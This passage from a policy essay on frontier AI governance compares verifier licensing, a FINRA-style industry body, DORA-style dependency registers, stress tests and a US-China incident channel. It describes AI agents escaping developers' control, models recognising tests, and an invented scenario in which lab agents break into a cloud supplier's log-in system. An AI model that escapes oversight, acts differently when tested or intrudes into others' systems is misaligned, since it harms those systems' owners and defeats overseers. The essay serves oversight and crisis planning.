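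*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes a system in which a public commission would license several private bodies. Each would publish safety standards, and developers could volunteer for certification and a yearly audit. In return, a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by its customers' misuse of a model. It would lose that protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for its own use of its models, so it could still be sued if an agent escaped from the company and harmed someone.

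Competition among verifiers should keep costs down and encourage new methods, including AI tools for monitoring, but it might also lead developers to choose the most lenient verifier. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent verifier's licence, which would strip all its clients of legal protection at once. A careful developer would therefore avoid a verifier known to be lax.

That threat may be hard to carry out. There are few frontier developers, and if most used one verifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits. Prosecutors faced a similar choice in 2005 with KPMG, which had sold illegal tax shelters. Andersen's collapse had left only four large accounting firms, and the government settled with KPMG without a trial, partly for fear of losing another. A fine or a temporary ban on new clients would be easier to use. The legal shield could also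 leave victims of misuse without compensation from anyone able to pay. Ball suggests that the full protection could apply only below a certain level of damage.

He also acknowledges that verifiers would need to hire from the industry they inspect. He suggests requiring staff to sell their shares in developers and limiting how many have recent industry experience. A yearly audit alone would be too infrequent for models that change every few weeks. But private bodies could start sooner than a new agency, and METR and others already do some of this work.

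*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a single industry body under public oversight. It would be modelled on FINRA, which inspects American securities firms, is funded by them, and answers to the SEC. Every developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. Laboratory staff would help write the audit rules, and the industry's money would pay inspectors market wages. Under voluntary audits, a developer that spends an extra month on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. The body could address this by making expert testing before release compulsory for all members.

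Critics worry that developers would run the body for their own benefit. The proposal's answer is that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and a formal body would at least give the government and outsiders a role. This is a fair point about influence, but a self-regulator in finance has failed badly before. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for not policing dealers who had coordinated their prices on the Nasdaq stock market. FINRA also has thousands of members, so no single firm can easily direct it. With five or ten developers, each would have a large say in its own rules, so the independent directors would need a majority.

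The American nuclear industry offers a more encouraging example. After Three Mile Island, plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they inspect one another's plants and grade them in confidence. Operators had a strong reason to cooperate because another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. But the institute warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The managers responsible left only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found operators asleep on duty and shut the plant in 1987. An AI industry body would need a regulator with similar power behind it, and the United States has no such regulator for AI.

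## Combining the information and rehearsing for a crisis

Five developers can each file a complete and truthful return while officials miss a weakness that they share. Suppose the five hold all frontier computing between them, and four of them rent part of theirs from the same cloud supplier:

| Developer | Share of all frontier computing | Part that comes from the supplier | Supplier's share of the total |
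|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| B | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| E | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| **All five** | **100%** | | **47%** |

The supplier accounts for 47 percent of the total, but no single return shows this. Even the supplier may not know, because it sees what it rents out but not what its customers own or rent elsewhere. Officials can work out the figure only if they combine the returns and all four developers identify the supplier in the same way.

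If the supplier failed, the four developers would all look for replacements at once. If the remaining suppliers and data centres could free a tenth of their capacity, that would be 5.3 percent of the total, or about a ninth of what the developers had lost. Most of the replacement capacity assumed in their emergency plans would be unavailable.

If every customer stores a copy of its model weights with the supplier, one intruder could reach the models of four of the five developers, so the 47 percent figure is the wrong one to use for theft. E would be as exposed as A. C might also be exposed, since its data-labelling contractor could run on the same cloud. Officials therefore have to combine the same returns differently for each kind of accident.

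### How finance maps its technology suppliers

Financial regulators have this problem with cloud computing. On 20 October 2025, a fault at an Amazon Web Services site in Virginia disrupted Lloyds Bank, the website of Britain's tax authority, and hundreds of other organisations.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes banks, insurers and other financial firms keep a register of their contracts for technology services. For each contract, the firm records who the supplier is, which of the firm's functions depend on the service and how hard the supplier would be to replace. For important functions, it also lists the subcontractors. National authorities pass the registers to the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets.

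The first registers were poor. In a 2024 trial with about 1,000 firms, only 6.5 percent of registers passed all 116 data-quality checks, although many of the rest failed only a few.

The authorities first collected the registers, then used them to decide which suppliers the whole system depends on, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). DORA sets four criteria for that decision: how much a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, whether they use it for critical functions, and whether they could switch to another supplier. In November 2025 the authorities named 19 critical providers, as Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under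 DORA*, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

One of the three authorities becomes the "lead overseer" of each provider. It can inspect the provider and fine it for refusing access. The provider does not have to follow the overseer's recommendations, but as a last resort national authorities can tell financial firms to stop using the provider.

Britain has a similar regime. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party", which must then map its supply chain, test its resilience and report serious incidents to the financial regulators. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later a House of Commons committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies, so the duties did not apply to anyone.

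AI itself is harder for financial authorities to map. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) drew on 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on how financial firms use AI, usually through occasional voluntary surveys, but they did not agree on what counts as AI. Many asked whether firms used AI from outside suppliers, but only a few asked how critical that AI was. Few collected data on whether firms with similar models might all trade the same way. The board found that financial firms still seemed to make little use of generative AI for critical functions, so authorities may have time to improve their questions.

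A register for frontier developers would take much less work than DORA's, because perhaps ten firms would file instead of thousands. Officials could also combine the two registers. For example, a bank might keep a second AI model in reserve in case the first one fails, without knowing that both developers run on the same cloud. The bank's register would list the two developers and the developers' registers would list the cloud, so only someone with both could see that the reserve would not help in a cloud outage.

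### What stress tests found

A map shows who depends on whom. A *stress test* adds to this by having firms estimate how much a specified bad scenario would harm them and what they would do next.

The best-known example is the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, which American bank regulators ran from February to May 2009. Investors did not trust banks' accounts and could not tell which banks might fail. More than 150 officials tested the 19 largest, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. The banks estimated their losses over two years under a forecast close to the consensus and a worse one, in which the economy shrank by 3.3 percent in 2009 and house prices fell by 22 percent. Officials compared the estimates across banks, corrected those that looked too optimistic, and calculated how much capital each bank would have left at the end of 2010.

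All 19 banks met the legal capital requirements when the test began. In the worse scenario they would lose about $600 billion, and ten of them would need a combined $75 billion more capital, including $34 billion for Bank of America. The banks' ordinary regulatory returns could not have produced these figures, because they recorded losses that had already happened and each bank used its own methods.

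The regulators published the results bank by bank, which they had never done before, and gave the ten banks six months to raise the money. The Treasury promised to supply whatever investors would not. Only GMAC, a car-loan company, needed new government money. The Treasury's promise was probably as important as the results, since a published shortfall with no way to fill it could have started a run.

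The scenario was not extreme, since it assumed average unemployment of 8.9 percent in 2009 and the actual figure was 9.3 percent. A test can also make banks look safer than they are. In July 2010 European regulators passed Ireland's two largest banks, and four months later Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

The American test added up what would happen to each bank but did not account for how one bank's response would affect the others. The Bank of England tried to account for this in its first *system-wide exploratory scenario*, which ran from June 2023 to November 2024. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds. The Bank described ten days of sharp falls in financial markets and asked each firm what it would do. It then combined the answers, worked out how they would change the market, and put the revised scenario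 to the firms in a second round.

The firms' plans conflicted. Some funds expected to borrow more from banks against their bonds, but the banks said they would refuse part of these requests. No fund could have reported this shortfall in an ordinary return, because it did not know what its bank would decide. Many firms also planned to sell corporate bonds, but few were willing to buy them. The exercise also indicated that pension investment funds had become more resilient since the 2022 crisis in the government bond market.

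The second exercise covers private markets, including private equity funds and lenders that are not banks. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote in his *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* that these markets had never been through an economic downturn at their present size. The Bank began this phase in June 2026 with a hypothetical five-year global recession, described in its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026). According to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026), the exercise has more than 40 participants, and in the scenario share prices fall by 35 percent, inflation reaches 7 percent and Britain's economy shrinks by 4 percent.

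PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets with first-ever sector-wide stress test* points out that the Bank does not regulate private equity and cannot compel these firms to take part. Apollo, Blackstone and Carlyle all agreed to anyway. AIMA, an industry body, has told its members that the Bank will publish only combined findings and nothing about individual firms. The final report is due in early 2027, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the exercise found anything new.

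A version for AI would need few participants. Officials could tell the five developers in the example that their shared supplier will be offline for two weeks, and ask what each would do in the first 48 hours. They would ask the supplier's competitors the same question. In the second round, officials would tell the participants that the developers together want to rent about nine times as much computing as is available. The developers would then have to say which work they would stop. One might keep serving customers but switch off monitoring of its internal agents, and a regulator would want to know that before it happened.

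### A macro-prudential system for AI

Financial regulators call a rule *macro-prudential* when it is meant to protect the whole financial system, and *micro-prudential* when it is meant to keep one firm sound. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that nearly all AI rules so far are micro-prudential, and proposes a two-layer system for the models that developers use internally. Mehta's proposal borrows from Basel III, the international standards for bank capital that followed the 2008 crisis.

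The first layer routes warnings. Developers' test teams, contractors, independent researchers and government testers would report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches, and faults such as hidden backdoors. A government coordinator would rank the reports and send each to a standing group specializing in cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or model theft. Each group would have agreed on its first steps in advance. The coordinator would also look for patterns that no single developer could see, such as the same kind of jailbreak succeeding at two companies within one reporting period.

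The second layer sets safeguards according to three scores. *Effective Compute-at-Risk* estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies training compute by a factor for the model's autonomy and another for its reach into other systems, each between 0 and 1. *Cumulative Red-Team Hours* totals the hours testers have spent attacking the model, giving less weight to testers who work for the developer or have limited access. The *Alignment Robustness Score* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

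Mehta works through an invented research agent with 3 × 10^26 operations of training compute. Its autonomy is about 0.70 and its reach about 0.15, which gives:

(3 × 10^26) × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

The developer has disclosed only some of the agent's permissions, so the true factors might be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. The coordinator uses these upper values and gets about 6.4 × 10^25. The incomplete disclosure therefore puts the agent in the strictest tier, which begins at 5 × 10^25.

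The testing score works like this:

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| **Total** | **1,680** | | | **588** |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. The agent has 588 hours and a score of 0.62. It would therefore lose its ability to write to other systems' code until an independent audit, and the developer could not give it more users or tools in the meantime.

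Mehta lists seven ways the system could fail:

| Failure | Main remedies proposed |
|---|---|
| Developers capture the regulator | Waiting periods before officials can join developers; technical experts on the regulator's staff |
| The government abuses the system to spy on or coerce developers | Legal limits on the use of data; court review; an expiry date for the law |
| Costs favour large developers | Duties that rise with capability; free compliance tools |
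| Developers move to countries without rules | Common minimum standards; recognition of other countries' checks |
| Rules slow useful research or drive it underground | Reviews of costs and benefits; a narrow perimeter |
| Developers rush to pass a limit before the rules tighten, or hide progress | Gradual tightening based on past averages; penalties for false reports |
| Developers improve their scores without reducing risk | Standard scoring tables; outside audits |

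Officials could not calculate these scores reliably today. Developers know their training compute and could count testers' hours, although the definitions would be disputed. But there is no agreed table for scoring autonomy or reach, and no standard set of tests for robustness. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Mehta calls the weights placeholders and concedes that the measurements needed to compare risks across developers do not exist. He notes that banking took decades to develop its own. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot and correcting the scores as evidence comes in.

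More data would not fix two of the problems. The first is that a developer can raise its testing score just by adding hours. The developer in the example could pass the 1,000-hour mark by giving its own team another 1,374 hours, even if the team found nothing and repeated old attacks. Mehta suggests discounting repeated work, but somebody would have to judge what counts as a repeat.

The damage score has a more serious flaw. Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems so far. If every developer doubled its agents' autonomy in the same year, the scores would not change, and a system meant to detect a build-up across the whole sector would miss this one unless its separate capability tests caught it. If only one developer did so, the others' scores would fall even though their agents were as dangerous as before. Officials could avoid both problems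 by measuring every model against the systems of a fixed base year.

Mehta accepts that the comparison with banks also has limits. A central bank can lend without limit to stop a run, but no agency has a similar tool once a dangerous model has spread. A critic could add that precise-looking scores may reassure officials more than rough ones, even though both rest on guesses. For now, the first layer is the more useful of the two, because a coordinator can compare reports of the same jailbreak without a formula.

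### Who should hold the combined picture

Somebody has to receive all of this information, which is now spread across different offices. California's Office of Emergency Services gets summaries of internal risk, the EU's AI Office gets reports on released models, the NSA runs classified tests, and the Commerce Department has its own agreement with Anthropic. New York and Illinois will each start collecting information in January.

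Secrecy rules make it hard to combine this information. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. California's SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports to the federal government and appropriate state agencies after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security, but it does not mention foreign governments. Developers' lawyers also worry that if a company shows one agency a legally privileged document, it may lose the right to withhold that document from people who sue it. Congress solved this problem for banks in 2006 by letting them give such documents to supervisors without losing the privilege. AI developers have no equivalent protection, but the banking rule would be easy to copy.

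In 2010, the United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to combine information about finance. The council brings together the heads of the main financial regulators under the Treasury secretary, and the Office of Financial Research collects data for it. Confidential information that members share with the council keeps its legal protection. The council can place a large nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary.

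That power has proved fragile. The council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a judge cancelled its designation, partly because the council had not considered what it would cost the company. The council released the other three by October 2018 and has not designated another such company since. It has also revised its procedure under successive presidents, most recently proposing changes in March 2026. Mehta cites that proposal as proof that even mature regimes change with politics. The council's 2012 designations of eight clearing and payment systems have lasted. These systems are shared infrastructure, so it is easier to show that many firms depend on them. An AI council might likewise do better to start with shared suppliers than with the developers themselves.

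The existing council could not take on the job, because it can designate only companies that mainly do financial business. The White House's Super Intelligence Force could do some of it, but no statute established it, and the next president could dissolve it in a day. A council created by law would last longer, though its members could still withhold information from one another. In 1998, the agencies that each had some of the information about LTCM were already meeting regularly.

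A combined store would also be worth stealing. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weak points. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but it had to warn the plants of the possibility. A foreign intelligence service that stole a file on frontier developers would learn which companies protect their weights badly and which supplier to attack.

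Officials can reduce the danger by leaving the most sensitive records with the developers and inspecting them there. They can also compute some totals without collecting the figures behind them. In the opening example, developer A could split its 15 into five random numbers that add up to 15, such as 40, −32, 7, −9 and 9. It would keep one and send one to each of the other four developers, who would do the same. Each developer would then add up the five numbers it held and give officials only that sum. The five sums add up to 47, the same total as the original figures, and officials never see any developer's individual figure. But they could not spot a false figure or tell which developer to call, so the method suits routine monitoring and public statistics better than an emergency.

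### The channel between the United States and China

Sharing information between rival governments is harder still. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American and Chinese leaders met in California in 2023 and discussed an emergency channel for AI, but when officials met in Switzerland the following year, the Chinese side dismissed the American concerns as theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. The idea returned in May 2026 because Mythos had alarmed both governments.

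In late September the United States and China agreed to create the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" and the Chinese one "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each country to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had publicly explained what would trigger a warning, who would run the channel or what would happen after a warning.

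After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The next dialogue is on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

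The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about which incidents the channel should cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An event like the Medicare break-in would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's. Triolo adds that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. The United States still has no such general requirement, so it could have a working channel to Beijing but no incident reports to send through it.

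China's commerce ministry describes the first AI dialogue as part of its trade talks with the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)), so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could also interrupt the channel. Having a line doesn't guarantee that anybody will answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Still, a warning is easy to send, and a government whose hospitals are under attack by an American company's AI agents has a strong reason to want to know that nobody ordered the attack.

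### A playbook for one incident

A playbook sets out in advance which facts officials need, who has them, and who may do what. In an invented case, the shared supplier from the opening example, whose customers include hospitals, finds AI agents inside the system that controls its customers' log-ins at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Fennick Labs, the invented developer whose quarterly return appears earlier, owns the agents and lost track of them during a training run. The table shows how American law applies as of November 2026, and includes EU law where it might matter.

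| | Facts officials need | Who has them | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First hour** | Are the agents still active? Which accounts do they control? Is any hospital affected? Who can stop them? | The supplier's security team; Fennick's staff on call; the hospitals | Fennick can stop its agents, and the supplier can suspend Fennick's account if their contract allows. No federal official has a clear power to order either |
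| **First day** | Did the agents copy anyone's weights? Which other customers have the same flaw? How can they repair it? Did the agents reach systems abroad? | The supplier; the other developers; the maker of the log-in software | CISA can order civilian federal agencies to repair or disconnect their systems, but can only advise companies. The FBI can seek warrants. California requires notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
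| **First week** | How did the agents get out? Did anyone notice signs earlier? Do other developers' agents do the same? When is it safe to resume? | Fennick's logs and employees; other developers; outside evaluators | Courts, Congress and the FTC can demand records. The EU's AI Office can ask questions if the model is on the European market. No federal official must approve a restart |

The hardest decision comes in the first hour. The supplier could suspend Fennick alone, but the agents may already control other customers' accounts. Shutting down all log-ins might stop the agents, but it might also cut four developers off from 47 percent of frontier computing and hospitals off from their records. The supplier's engineers would make that choice on their own unless an official could tell them within minutes which hospitals depended on the system and had no backup. To do that, the official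 needs a copy of the sector map that is printed or stored outside the same cloud.

By the end of the first day, someone should have told Fennick to preserve its logs and told the other developers what to look for. Officials should mark the early findings as provisional, because Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of its own models' behaviour. If the agents had reached a Chinese network, someone would also have to decide whether to use the new channel, and there is no agreed threshold for using it.

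The last column of the table has little in it, and the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic would not fill it. Export controls can restrict which foreigners use a model, but they do not stop an American company from running its own agents. The president has wider emergency powers, but Congress wrote most of them for wars, foreign threats or shortages, and lawyers would argue over whether they apply. Legislators could instead let a named official order a developer to stop specific agents for, say, 72 hours, with written reasons and quick review by a court. If the order were mistaken, the developer would lose three days of work and perhaps some customers. Developers may fear that officials would use the power after every minor breach, so the law should limit it to agents that have reached someone else's systems or that the developer cannot account for.

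Nobody will know whether the playbook works until people try it. Mehta would run exercises with scenarios such as the theft of a model by an insider, and measure how long participants take to rank the reports, how long the intruder stays inside, and how many organisations carry out the repair. The Fennick case could run in two rounds, as the Bank of England's exercises do, so that the hospitals in the second round have to deal with what the supplier decided in the first. An official could also run a simpler test, without a scenario, by ringing every emergency contact on the developers' registration forms at two o'clock on a Saturday morning and counting how many answer and how many of those have the authority to stop their company's agents.
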